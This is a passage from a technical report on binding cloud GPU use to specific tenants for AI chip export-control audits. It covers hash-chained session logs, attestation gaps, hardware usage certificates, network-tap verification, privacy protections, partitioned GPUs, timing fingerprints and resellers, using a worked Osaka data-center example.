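Account A-5120 belongs to a restricted company. In January the provider tries to hide this by changing the account in entry 2 to Hakone's. The hash of entry 2 is now e802, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b37c, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that the chain is broken.

The provider could make the log consistent again by putting e802 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 90d4 to, say, 1f6b. To detect this change, someone outside the company must have kept the old hash, so the provider should have to send its latest hash to the auditor every day. Hakone's signature also helps, because Hakone signed a version of entry 3 that contained b37c. The provider would need new signatures from Hakone and every other tenant that had signed a later entry.

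The last entry, entry 3, has less protection because no later entry contains its hash, 90d4. If the provider deletes it, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and only an outside copy of that hash would expose the deletion.

Even a perfect chain does not reveal a session that the provider never recorded. Entry 3 starts 37 hours after entry 2 ends. If the restricted company had 7C1E for all of that time without the provider recording it, every hash and signature would still be correct, and the GPU would appear to have been idle.

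### Authentic, complete and continuous records

A log can be authentic without being complete. It is authentic if the named parties signed the entries and nobody has changed them, and complete if every session has an entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on a similar distinction. An inspector has to check that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and comply with the rules, and also that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known chips or in a data center the inspector doesn't know about.

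A log is continuous if its evidence covers all of each session. Attestation at intervals covers only a small part. Suppose the auditor checks 7C1E every hour and each check takes one second. Hakone's first session lasted 57 hours, so the auditor would make 58 checks, including one at the start and one at the end, and would have evidence for 58 seconds. The rest, more than 99.9 percent of the session, would be 57 gaps of nearly an hour each.

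A provider that knew the schedule could exploit those gaps. If it needed five minutes to hand the GPU to another customer and five to return it, the other customer could use 7C1E for about 50 minutes in every hour, or 47.5 hours in all. Hakone would notice its job running very slowly, but might say nothing if it was cooperating with the provider.

Random timing makes this much riskier for the same number of checks. If checks occur independently at an average of one per hour, the chance that a diversion lasting *d* hours escapes all of them is *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. That is 37 percent for one hour and five percent for three. This assumes that a check during the diversion would fail. It would if the answer had to come from Hakone's virtual machine over its live session with the GPU, but not if the auditor accepted a report from the GPU alone, because the GPU signs any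 nonce it receives.

A record kept in the hardware could cover the time between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware, to show whether that firmware has been running continuously. A similar counter could advance whenever a GPU moved to a different virtual machine. Two reports with the same count would then show that the GPU had stayed with Hakone in between. NVIDIA's attestation results do not include such a count.

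### Comparing the log with other records

An auditor can look for missing sessions by checking for unaccounted time. The log covers 224 hours from the start of entry 1 to the end of entry 3, and the three sessions account for 173 of them. The provider has to explain the other 51. If the rules also required signed entries for idle time, a provider hiding a session would have to make a false statement, which other records might contradict.

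Cloud providers already have many such records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers collect, using privacy policies, other public information and conversations with companies. The paper, which dates from when President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, proposed that providers keep records for regulators. It rated this as highly feasible because providers already needed the data for billing, maintenance and fraud detection.

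| Record | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer falsify it? | What it could show about the 37-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Much of it | Who connected to the provider |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all | Whether anyone received a bill |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed | Whether machines were busy |
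| Utilization of individual accelerators | Some did | In part, probably at a cost in speed | Whether 7C1E was busy |

Heim and colleagues asked whether a customer could falsify these records. An auditor of the Osaka log must also consider whether the provider falsified them, because the provider produces all four. A dishonest provider that leaves a session out of its log can also leave it out of its invoices. It would find it harder to change records from outsiders, such as the power company, the network carrier and the bank.

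Those outside records are usually less precise. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 37 hours at full load would use about 26 kilowatt-hours, far more than an idle GPU would. A meter on 7C1E alone would show this clearly. On a meter shared by 32 such GPUs, one more busy GPU would add about three percent of their combined maximum, which ordinary variation could hide. Baker and colleagues write that one sensor per chip would give the smallest errors but require millions of devices, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less exact.

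Other proposed checks include taps that record samples of the data passing between machines, and audits of whether an organization's cash flows add up. An organization can forge financial documents too, but this is riskier where employees can report it safely. Comparing these records is much more likely to reveal a large hidden operation than 37 hours of hidden use on one GPU. That may be enough for the export rule, whose threshold is 758 H100s.

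### Having the chip record its own work

In another of Baker and colleagues' proposals, the AI chips would sign certificates of what they had computed. When a customer loads a job, it would declare whether the job trains or runs a model, and where in memory the model and data are. System software on the machines would check the declaration, or log data for a later check, and the hardware would sign the result. The paper describes four ways to expose a certificate that someone had deleted or never let the chip make:

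- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage where the number can only go up. If the signed count is four and the provider produces three certificates, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power. The inspector gives the chip a password at startup, and the chip can return it later only if nobody has cut the power.
- Each certificate states how many GPU-hours the job used, and the total has to match what the chips could have done.
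- The chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

The counter would have prevented the Osaka provider from hiding the extra session on 7C1E by leaving it out of the log. But it works only if nobody can start the chip with software that skips the certificates. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough, and point out that many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

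A limited, open-source version of such certificates exists, but the version that would make a log complete exists only as an outline. The certificates describe models, data and code, so a regulator who wants to know about customers would still need the provider's or tenant's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting workloads on AI accelerators needs more research before governments could rely on it.

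Some researchers are looking for methods that do not depend on the chip's own security. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the finding that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. It tests four kinds of measurement, including timed calculations and checks of the GPU's memory contents, and reports that they remain workable on noisy and virtualized systems. In principle, an auditor could use them to detect activity on a GPU that the log lists as idle, since any other job would compete with the measurements for the processor and memory. They would not identify who was running that job.

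### Hashes for the verifier, plaintext for the operator

A more ambitious design removes the operator's choice of what to log. It comes from Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The intended setting is a treaty between rival governments. The verifier doesn't trust the operator's chips, and the operator fears that the verifier's equipment will steal its models. The system would work as follows:

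1. A network tap copies all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside. It hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting the contents, and signs the hashes.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. A passive splitter sends the same signal to the operator and the verifier, and both store it. The tap sends no timestamps, because it could hide stolen information in their last digits. Each side notes the time of arrival instead.
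3. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which files or requests.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
5. The operator feeds that plaintext into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, some trusted by the operator and some by the verifier. Each side's computers check the plaintext against the hashes, rerun the computation and test whether it followed the agreed rules.
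6. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, a short result leaves the facility.

The operator fails outright if it can't produce the plaintext or if the plaintext doesn't match its hash. If the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, but a technical fault could also be the cause, so the parties have to investigate. They also investigate if the two sides' computers give different results, in which case none is released.

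This arrangement handles missing sessions much better than the Osaka log does. The tap hashes everything that crosses the link, including traffic from any session the operator leaves out of the manifest, so a random challenge could land on that traffic. The verifier would also notice if the hashes stopped arriving.

The result depends on physical security that leaves the operator no untapped way to get data in or out, so Cankaya calls for guards, inspections, and sensors for suspicious radio or acoustic signals. The taps also provide no information about a data center that does not have them.

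The system alone would not establish who the customers were. The manifest contains the operator's claims about what its servers did, and rerunning a job can confirm that a certain model produced a certain output, but not for whom. The tap would hash an account name in the traffic like any other text. For an export rule, the operator would still have to combine the hashes with session records signed by tenants.

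Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya presents it as a draft for other specialists to criticize and lists open questions, including how much of the outgoing traffic an operator could explain. In principle, engineers could assemble the system from existing components and add it to existing data centers. Cankaya wants it to cost less than ten percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than one percent.

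A related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also uses a verifier's device to record commitments to the traffic and challenge random outputs. It measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less room there is to smuggle out the results of a secret job. The more general *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, estimates that governments could verify AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would first require them to build special-purpose hardware and a data center that all parties had verified.

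### The privacy objection

The main objection to these records is that they link customers to machines and times. A competitor who obtained the Osaka log could see when Hakone was training models and on how many GPUs, and might guess when Hakone would release a product. A government could use the same log to find out which companies or research groups were doing work it disliked.

In 2007, long before anyone attested a GPU, McCune, Perrig and colleagues warned in *Turtles All The Way Down* that if a website could identify a computer from its attestation, it might use a single purchase to link the computer to a person, then track that person's later visits. They judged that the anonymous forms of attestation then available still had privacy problems.

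The objection applies to every method of binding a customer to a chip. An issuer of account-bound nonces must know which account each nonce belongs to, and a tenant's key can link all the sessions it signs. A log increases the harm because it collects these links in one place and keeps them.

Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of the most powerful AI systems concerns a small number of large companies, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This is reasonable for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, but less so for the export rule, because a provider can't tell whether a customer has crossed the threshold without counting that customer's smaller sessions. The provider would therefore have to log small customers too.

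A provider can use commitments to hide names in the log and still let an auditor check entries. As with an account-bound nonce, the provider hashes the account together with a fresh random value and records only the result. It reveals both inputs for the entries the auditor picks and keeps the rest secret. However, machine identifiers and times stay visible, so someone who already knew that Hakone had worked through a particular weekend might recognize its sessions.

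Fresh commitments also prevent an auditor from adding up one customer's use, because the same account looks different in every entry. Giving each customer a fixed pseudonym solves this. The auditor could see that customer 8815 had 400 B200s at once, which is over the export threshold, without knowing its name. The body that certified the customer's key could also note whether the customer was restricted, so that the auditor could ignore unrestricted customers. That body would have to make sure that no company received two pseudonyms, or the company could divide its GPUs between them.

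The certifier would reveal the name behind a pseudonym only under legal process, such as a court order. Heim and colleagues propose a similar division, in which regulators can request high-level data on computing use, but the details stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. The protection depends on how reliable the courts and the certifier are. A thief or a foreign government that got the list of names could match every pseudonym in the log to a name, so it would be safer to encrypt the list and split the key between two institutions.

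A provider can also limit how long it keeps the records. If it uses commitments, it can delete the random values after a fixed period, which makes the old entries practically impossible to open but leaves the hash chain intact. It would also have to delete the matching invoices and login records, and the attestation evidence if that contained the tenant's key. Investigators could then no longer re-examine old sessions. Cankaya wants old evidence to remain available because future software may detect tricks that today's software misses, and a cheater who expects the evidence to be deleted after a year only has to avoid detection for that year.

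## What the proofs cover on a virtualized or shared accelerator

In the examples so far, Hakone Robotics had all of GPU 7C1E, but many cloud customers rent less. A company testing a small model may need only part of a GPU for an hour, and a provider earns more by putting several such customers on one chip. The signed report still describes the whole chip, but an auditor needs to know how much of it each customer had.

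### How providers divide accelerators

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets a physical server without the provider's hypervisor and installs its own operating system and GPU driver. In whole-GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns one or more entire GPUs to a virtual machine, and only that machine's driver can use them (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). In both arrangements, a report on the GPU covers everything the tenant has, so the lack of an allocation field in the report does little harm.

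NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units, cache and memory. The driver gives each partition an identifier, but none of the 31 claims in NVIDIA's attestation results contains it, so when tenants share a chip, the results don't identify which partition each one is using. Gu and colleagues also cite research from 2023 that found problems with the isolation between partitions.

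With a virtual GPU (vGPU), software on the host presents one physical GPU to several virtual machines as if each had its own. The virtual machines may take turns on the whole chip (time-slicing), or each may get a MIG partition. NVIDIA offers time-slicing on all its architectures and partition-based vGPUs on Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. On two of its Blackwell RTX PRO models, several virtual machines can take turns on one partition. The attestation report has no field that identifies which virtual machine was using the GPU when the GPU signed the report.

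Containers are packaged programs that share an operating system, so several customers' containers can use one GPU through one driver. The GPU's report does not list these containers, but the virtual machine's report can include some information about them. Intel's TDX has four registers to which software can add measurements after launch, and Eisoldt and colleagues note that one of these registers can record events from applications. If the measured software recorded every container it started, the report would show which programs had run, but not which customers had started them.

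In serverless computing, the customer sends a job or a question, and the provider runs it on whichever machine is free. A language model provider may process requests from dozens of customers in a single pass through the GPU. Attestation can show that the provider's software is running on an H100, but no customer has a share of the chip that a hardware report could identify.

### Which arrangements work with confidential computing

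NVIDIA's documentation for Hopper and Blackwell describes confidential computing only for whole GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list passthrough of one or several GPUs but no mode that uses MIG or vGPU. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* explicitly rules out vGPU for confidential containers on the H100 and H200.

A confidential virtual machine on Hopper can have either one GPU or all eight in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. On Blackwell it can have up to eight, and Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between GPUs, which Hopper does not. In August 2025, NVIDIA added support for running several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). The release notes list Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once, as unsupported but possible in a future release.

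The rule for confidential containers is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, all the GPUs on a host must be assigned to a single virtual machine. This wastes GPUs when a customer needs only one, but it makes an auditor's work easier because nobody else can be using the rest.

NVIDIA once appeared to plan for confidential tenants to share a GPU. In the developer forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user recalled that the first white paper had a figure showing several confidential tenants on one GPU. The newer paper no longer seemed to include that case, so the user asked whether NVIDIA currently supports it and what it would require. Another user guessed that the hardware might allow it with MIG, but had not tried it.

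It is unclear whether a partitioned Rubin GPU can attest. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as a supported platform alongside Hopper and Blackwell, but the 2025 white paper and release notes do not cover it.

Bare metal is the newest option. NVIDIA describes it as a deployment for AI labs with dedicated machines, in which the tenant controls the host and all its software. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, dates the announcement for existing Grace Blackwell systems to October 21, 2026, and says that tenants must build and secure the host's operating system themselves. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support status "changes quickly", so any list of options may soon be out of date.

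### Seven tenants on one GPU

Suppose a future driver lets GPU 7C1E attest while partitioned, with the report format unchanged. The Osaka provider divides it into seven equal partitions and rents one to Hakone and the rest to six other companies.

The issuer computes seven account-bound nonces, and 7C1E signs seven reports. The reports have the same device identifier and measurements and differ only in their nonces. They would be just as valid if the provider swapped Hakone's partition with a neighbor's, or gave Hakone two partitions and another tenant none.

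The seven reports also weaken a safeguard against assigning the same chip twice. When each tenant had a whole GPU, an outside verifier could accept only one report per GPU in each challenge period, and a second report would expose the double assignment. Now that a GPU can have seven tenants, the verifier has to accept seven reports, so a provider with one real tenant could obtain the other six for accounts that had no partition.

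Sharing a chip also makes counts of computing power unreliable. If seven tenants share an H100, an auditor who credited each with the whole chip named in its report would count 110,824 TPP instead of 15,832. Dividing 15,832 by seven gives about 2,262 TPP per tenant, but this is right only if the partitions are equal, and MIG also allows unequal ones.

A single nonce for all seven tenants would solve part of this. The issuer hashes each tenant's account, partition and share together with a fresh random value. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeatedly, until one 32-byte value remains (a Merkle tree). 7C1E signs that value. The issuer gives Hakone its own entry and three other hashes, from which Hakone can recompute the signed value without learning who its neighbors are. The verifier can go back to accepting one report per period, and the provider has committed to one complete division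 of the chip. But the GPU signs the value without checking it, so the division is still only the provider's claim.

The seven tenant keys have a different weakness. Each company has its own confidential virtual machine, whose report names a workload key, and each company signs a statement approving that key. An auditor can conclude that seven key holders approved seven virtual machines, but cannot link all seven to the chip by the method used for a whole GPU. With a whole GPU, measured software in the virtual machine requested the GPU's report over its encrypted session. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 negotiates one secret with one driver in one virtual machine, then derives 44 keys for its channels from that secret. Seven virtual machines therefore cannot each have such a session with 7C1E unless NVIDIA changes the firmware, and perhaps the chip.

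Without those sessions, only the host's configuration links a workload key to a partition, by recording which virtual machine each partition is assigned to. The provider controls the host and could change the configuration between two attestations.

Each of the seven session records shows which partition the tenant was allocated. If every tenant signs its own entry, the provider cannot later change Hakone's partition in the log. An auditor can also check that two tenants never have the same partition at the same time and that the shares never add up to more than one GPU. If Hakone leaves at noon and nobody replaces it, the log should show one-seventh of the chip as idle. A provider that gave the idle partition to a neighbor without recording it would still pass all these checks, and 7C1E would sign the same reports as before.

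| Evidence from the seven tenants | What it establishes | What still depends on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account-bound nonces | 7C1E signed values computed from seven accounts | Whether each account had a partition, which one, and how large |
| Tenant keys | Seven key holders approved seven virtual machines | Whether those machines were using 7C1E |
| Session records with both signatures | Each tenant agreed to the partition, share and times in its entry | Whether the provider had divided the hardware that way |

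To link a key to a partition, the GPU would have to sign the missing facts itself. A report for partition *p* could have the form

*G*<sub>p</sub> = Sign(attestation key; *m*, *n*, *p*, *z*, *H*(*s*)),

where *m* stands for the GPU's measurements, *n* is the nonce, *z* is the partition's share of the chip, and *s* is the record of the handshake that set up the partition's encrypted session. Hakone's virtual machine would include a hash of *G*<sub>p</sub> in its own report, as it already could for a whole GPU. The value *H*(*s*) prevents Hakone from presenting a neighbor's report, because Hakone's virtual machine took part in a different handshake. The firmware would also have to enforce the division, since otherwise the host could report one layout and run another.

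### From one tenant to the next

Even a tenant with a whole GPU has it only temporarily. When Hakone's first session on 7C1E ends, its virtual machine shuts down and the session's encryption keys disappear. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU's security processor can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anyone outside can read it. This protects Hakone's data from the next tenant, account A-5120.

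The wipe doesn't change the chip's identity, so the last report from Hakone's session and the first from A-5120's could be identical except for their nonces. A report taken before the handover is therefore no evidence of who had the GPU afterwards.

The encrypted session is a better test than the chip's identity. Only Hakone's virtual machine has the keys to its session with 7C1E, and a reset destroys them. If that virtual machine can still get a report over the original session, nobody has reset the GPU since the session began. The auditor has to trust the measured software to correctly identify the session as the original one. If the GPU included a hash of the handshake in every report, the auditor could check this directly by comparing two reports.

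Partitions make handovers between tenants harder to track. A provider can't reset all of GPU 7C1E when one tenant leaves, because that would interrupt the other six. The GPU has to clear that tenant's partition while the rest keep running, so a count of resets wouldn't include the handover. Tracking handovers would require a separate count for each partition.

Researchers worked on attestation between tenants before GPUs supported it. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues described Bolted, a system for renting physical servers to customers who do not fully trust the provider. They worried that one tenant might infect a server's firmware and then spy on the next.

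In Bolted, an unassigned server first enters an "airlock", a network where it cannot reach other tenants' machines. Its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip also used in the Proof of Cloud design, signs measurements of the firmware and startup software. An attestation service compares these measurements with a list of approved values. If the server fails, it goes to an isolated pool; if it passes, it joins the tenant's network and receives the keys for the tenant's encrypted disks and traffic. The tenant can run the attestation service itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's verdict.

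After the tenant leaves, firmware clears the server's memory at the next startup, before any other software can read it. This protection assumes that the provider cannot replace the firmware remotely. The tenant's files are on network storage, so no disk needs wiping.

The prototype could allocate and prepare a physical server in about three minutes, and attestation increased that time by about 25 percent. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues tested it partly on 16 servers that had no TPM, using a software substitute with delays taken from real hardware. They could not attest the firmware of GPUs or network cards, because no standard method existed, so malware in a GPU could have survived a handover. NVIDIA's attestation has since closed much of that gap.

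Bolted also addressed the problem of evidence going out of date. Linux can keep a running record, protected by the TPM, of every program it loads, and the attestation service can check that record throughout the rental. Software that was not on the tenant's list would trigger an alarm, and the tenant could withdraw the machine's keys. This extends the evidence past the handover, but it tracks only software, so two tenants running the same approved programs could have records that look alike.

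Bolted relied on the provider to establish who had each server. The provider published which TPM belonged to which server, so that a tenant could confirm it had received the machine it reserved. The service that assigned servers to tenants was the one part that the provider had to run and that tenants could not attest. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues kept it to about 3,000 lines of code so that people could inspect it. This arrangement was reasonable for protecting tenants, but an export auditor would have to trust the same service to determine who had the server.

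### One tenant on many machines

A training job on 800 H100s, with eight in each virtual machine, produces 100 separate sets of evidence. Nothing in the hardware reports shows that these virtual machines are working on the same job or for the same company.

A cooperative tenant can show this easily. Hakone could sign one statement listing all 100 workload keys, and the auditor could check each virtual machine's evidence against the list. Device identifiers prevent anyone from counting the same GPU twice. AMD's provider-wide signing key removes part of this protection. It lets a provider move workloads around its cloud, as Eisoldt and colleagues explain, and an auditor could not tell from the processor's report that a virtual machine had moved.

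The export rule gives tenants a reason to understate how many GPUs they use, and signatures are poorly suited to preventing that. If Hakone signs for 800 GPUs, the auditor knows that someone with its key accepted at least 800. Hakone may have others that it didn't sign for, or that it signed for with a different key. To show that a customer has no more than a certain number, an auditor must also account for every other GPU in the data center.

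The obvious way to hide the work is to split it between accounts. A restricted company could open ten accounts in the names of ten subsidiaries and rent 80 H100s through each. Account-bound nonces would correctly show 1,266,560 TPP for each account, although the total of 12,665,600 is over the threshold. Each subsidiary could have its own certified key, and a log that used pseudonyms would give each a different one. The provider would have to discover the common parent through its KYC checks, and then someone would have to add up the TPP across the accounts.

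Even good ownership checks may not be enough when a customer rents from unrelated providers. If the company rents 400 H100s from each of two providers, each data center supplies 6,332,800 TPP, and neither is over the threshold. The rule adds sites together only if they are linked, and both providers may be unable to tell whether the customer's own software links them. An auditor could see the total only if both providers submitted their session records to the same place and used the same identifier for the customer.

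### Identifying a rented GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs, particularly consumer models on cheaper marketplaces, offer the tenant no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests whether an ordinary tenant could identify such a GPU by measuring it. The paper assumes that the provider may substitute a different GPU, move the job, or lie about the location.

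The method measures how long a GPU's many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, take to reach different regions of memory. These times vary slightly because the distances inside the chip vary. The tenant runs a program that makes one unit at a time read from memory and records the delays in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each region. The program summarizes the table and hashes the summary together with its own code, its settings and some network measurements. The result is a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

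Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs (a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200) and tested the claims that the timings identify a chip, that they reveal its class, and that network delays confirm its location.

| Test | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the timings stay the same? | RTX 5090, six hours at full load | Median variation of 0.09 clock cycles |
| Do they tell chips apart? | RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 | Correct chip for all 358 processing units |
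| Do they reveal the class of hardware? | V100, H200 and B200 | No split on the V100; two groups of 66 units on the H200 and two of 74 on the B200 |
| Does network delay expose false locations? | A host in Sofia; the B200; the V100 | 9 of the 10 false sites listed for Sofia ruled out; 11 of 11 for each of the other two |

The stability result is strong. On the B200, a read between the package's two dies took 30 cycles longer, a difference more than 300 times the ordinary variation. The location results are also good, at least where many measuring stations are nearby. The measurements placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and the V100 within 270. For the host in Sofia, which had fewer useful stations, the test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as its location.

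The perfect score for telling chips apart came from comparing two different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so a tenant could have distinguished them by counting the units. A dishonest provider is more likely to substitute another GPU of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test that case, and rely on earlier research for the claim that timings can distinguish two chips of the same model.

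They also argue that the timings defeat a relay, because a computer in the approved building could not reproduce the distant GPU's pattern. But in their B200 test, the location measurement timed replies from an open network port, not from the GPU, so like other location checks it locates whichever machine answers. A tenant that had measured a GPU once could also give an outside verifier the same numbers later, since no hardware key signs them. The certificate is most useful to a tenant that runs the measurement itself to check whether the provider has switched its GPU.

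The timing pattern can identify the machine but not the tenant, because the timings come from the layout of the chip and hardly change under heavy load. If A-5120 ran the program on 7C1E after Hakone had left, it would get the same pattern Hakone did. Hakone could sign its certificate with its own key, but that would show only that Hakone vouched for the numbers.

A tenant using the method in one partition would presumably measure only the processing units it could use, and their pattern might eventually show which part of the chip the tenant had. Alpay and Alpay measured whole GPUs and left interference between tenants to other research, so nobody yet knows whether another tenant's work would obscure the pattern.

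### What each binding covers, by type of allocation

The table assumes that the chip's signing key is secret and that an independent body has certified the tenant's key. "Open" means that current evidence cannot establish the link.

| Allocation | Account-bound nonce | Tenant-held key | Session record with both signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Account to whole GPU, if the issuer has the right account | Open for GPUs, until NVIDIA publishes what the host's evidence contains | Whole server, as agreed by both parties |
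| Whole GPU in a confidential virtual machine | Account to whole GPU, if the issuer has the right account | Key to GPU, through measured software | Whole GPU, with device evidence at each check |
| MIG partition | Account to chip; open for the partition | Key to virtual machine; open for the partition | Partition as agreed; open for device evidence |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Account to chip; open for the share of time | Key to virtual machine; open for the share of time | Share as agreed; open for device evidence |
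| Container in a shared virtual machine | Account to chip; open for the container | Key to container, only if measured software records both | Container as agreed; device evidence covers the whole virtual machine |
| Serverless job | Provider's account to chip; open for the customer | Provider's key to its own software; open for the customer | Provider's request log; customers do not normally sign |

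For MIG, the change would be a report that includes the partition's identifier, share and session, as in *G*<sub>p</sub> above. NVIDIA might be able to add the identifier and share in firmware. Separate encrypted sessions may need new hardware, and only NVIDIA can say whether Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin chips already have it.

When tenants take turns on a GPU (time-slicing), a proof has to show how long each one used it as well as who they were. Software on the host schedules the turns, so the GPU would have to count each session's processing time and sign the totals. If seven tenants took equal turns for an hour, each total should be about eight and a half minutes. A total of 20 minutes for one tenant would show that the provider had favored it.

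On bare metal, the tenant controls the software that collects the evidence. That is fine for a tenant protecting itself from its provider, but an auditor who suspects the tenant would need the hardware to measure the host's operating system and include the tenant's key in the same signed report. NVIDIA's new bare-metal mode may allow this.

Linking containers and serverless jobs to customers would require only new software. For containers, a measured program could record each container's image and its customer's key in one of the registers that TDX provides. For serverless jobs, the provider could run a measured gateway that accepted only requests signed with a customer's certified key and issued a signed receipt for the GPU time each request used. The receipts would be as reliable as the gateway's code, so outsiders would have to be able to inspect it. Customers would also have to start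 signing their requests. Most now send an access token, which anyone who obtains it can use.

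## What the proofs cover after resale or lending

Even if a hardware report identified every tenant's exact share of a chip, a tenant might be renting that share for someone else. Companies that rent GPUs often sublet them, run jobs for clients, or host a model that answers strangers' questions. Skeptics conclude that proving the tenant's identity reveals little about the end user. Defenders reply that the proof at least gives investigators a named company that has to answer for how it used the chip.

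### The companies between a chip and its user

Up to six parties can be involved in owning, running and using a GPU. An owner buys the chip, and a data-center operator supplies the building and the power. A cloud provider runs the machines and rents them out, sometimes to a reseller that rents them in bulk and sublets them. The reseller's customer trains or runs a model, and if the customer hosts the model for others, the people who send it questions are users too.

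The Commerce Department reorganized its approval program for data centers in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since rescinded. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the department did so partly because different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the systems and have access to the computing.

Marketplaces can add another intermediary. NVIDIA (2025) announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers can find GPUs from providers such as CoreWeave, Lambda and SoftBank. Developers can buy directly from the provider, so the provider can check who they are. If a marketplace instead rented GPUs in bulk and resold them under its own account, the provider would see only the marketplace as its customer. NVIDIA also expected other GPU marketplaces to join Lepton, so an offer could pass through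 two marketplaces.

| Party | Role | What can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the GPUs and may lease them out | Purchase records; an owner's certificate for the server |
| Data-center operator | Supplies the building and power | A registry that links machines to sites |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the machines | Its signature on session records |
| Reseller | Holds the account with the provider | Account-bound nonce, tenant-held key, tenant's signature on session records |
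| Reseller's customer | Runs the workload | The reseller's records |
| User of a hosted model | Sends questions to the model | The customer's request log |

All three bindings normally identify the reseller, because the reseller is the provider's tenant. A tenant-held key could identify the reseller's customer instead, if the customer started the virtual machines and signed for them. But the provider has no account for the customer, so an auditor would need proof that the reseller had given the customer access.

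Resale also weakens an argument for regulating computing through cloud providers. In their 2023 proposal for customer checks, Egan and Heim wrote that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, so targeted controls would require no loss of privacy. This is true when customers do their own work, but when the customer is a reseller, the provider knows only the reseller's total. To learn more, the provider would have to ask for the names of companies with which it has no contract.

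### A reseller with 1,000 GPUs

Kitano Compute, an invented reseller, rents 1,000 H200s from the Osaka provider, whose data center has 4,000. Kitano's owners are all Japanese, and it has passed the provider's KYC checks. It sublets 800 of the GPUs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen and the other 200 to Japanese companies.

At 15,832 TPP each, the 800 GPUs supply 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the export rule's threshold of 12,000,000. An auditor now collects every proof described so far. Using account-bound nonces, the auditor gets 1,000 signed reports under Kitano's account. Kitano has signed for the workload key in each virtual machine, and the session records have both companies' signatures and no gaps. The Shenzhen company doesn't appear anywhere in this evidence, even though all of it is accurate.

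If Kitano sublets 700 GPUs to the Shenzhen company instead, the total is 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold. The evidence shows Kitano with 1,000 GPUs in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from it which one applies.

| H200s sublet to the Shenzhen company | TPP it receives | Above the threshold? | TPP attested to Kitano | TPP attested to the Shenzhen company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes | 15,832,000 | 0 |
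| 700 | 11,082,400 | No | 15,832,000 | 0 |

The result for 700 GPUs also depends on facts outside Kitano's lease. If a second reseller in the same data center sublet 58 H200s to the Shenzhen company, the company's total would rise to 12,000,656 TPP and cross the threshold. The older control applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing. The Shenzhen company has 17.5 percent of the provider's GPUs. If the data center contained only Kitano's 1,000 GPUs, the company would have 70 percent, and the older control would apply on BIS's reading even if the company's total stayed below the new threshold.

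Proof of tenancy does put an upper limit on how many chips a tenant can pass on. A reseller with 757 H200s cannot put a customer over the threshold by itself. An auditor looking for large hidden customers could therefore start with tenants that have 758 or more, then look at groups of smaller resellers that might share a customer.

### How the export rule reaches past the direct customer

The November 2026 rule covers computing that a data center provides "to or for" a restricted company, including indirect access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review. The rule therefore covers Kitano's sublease of 800 GPUs, although Kitano is not a restricted company.

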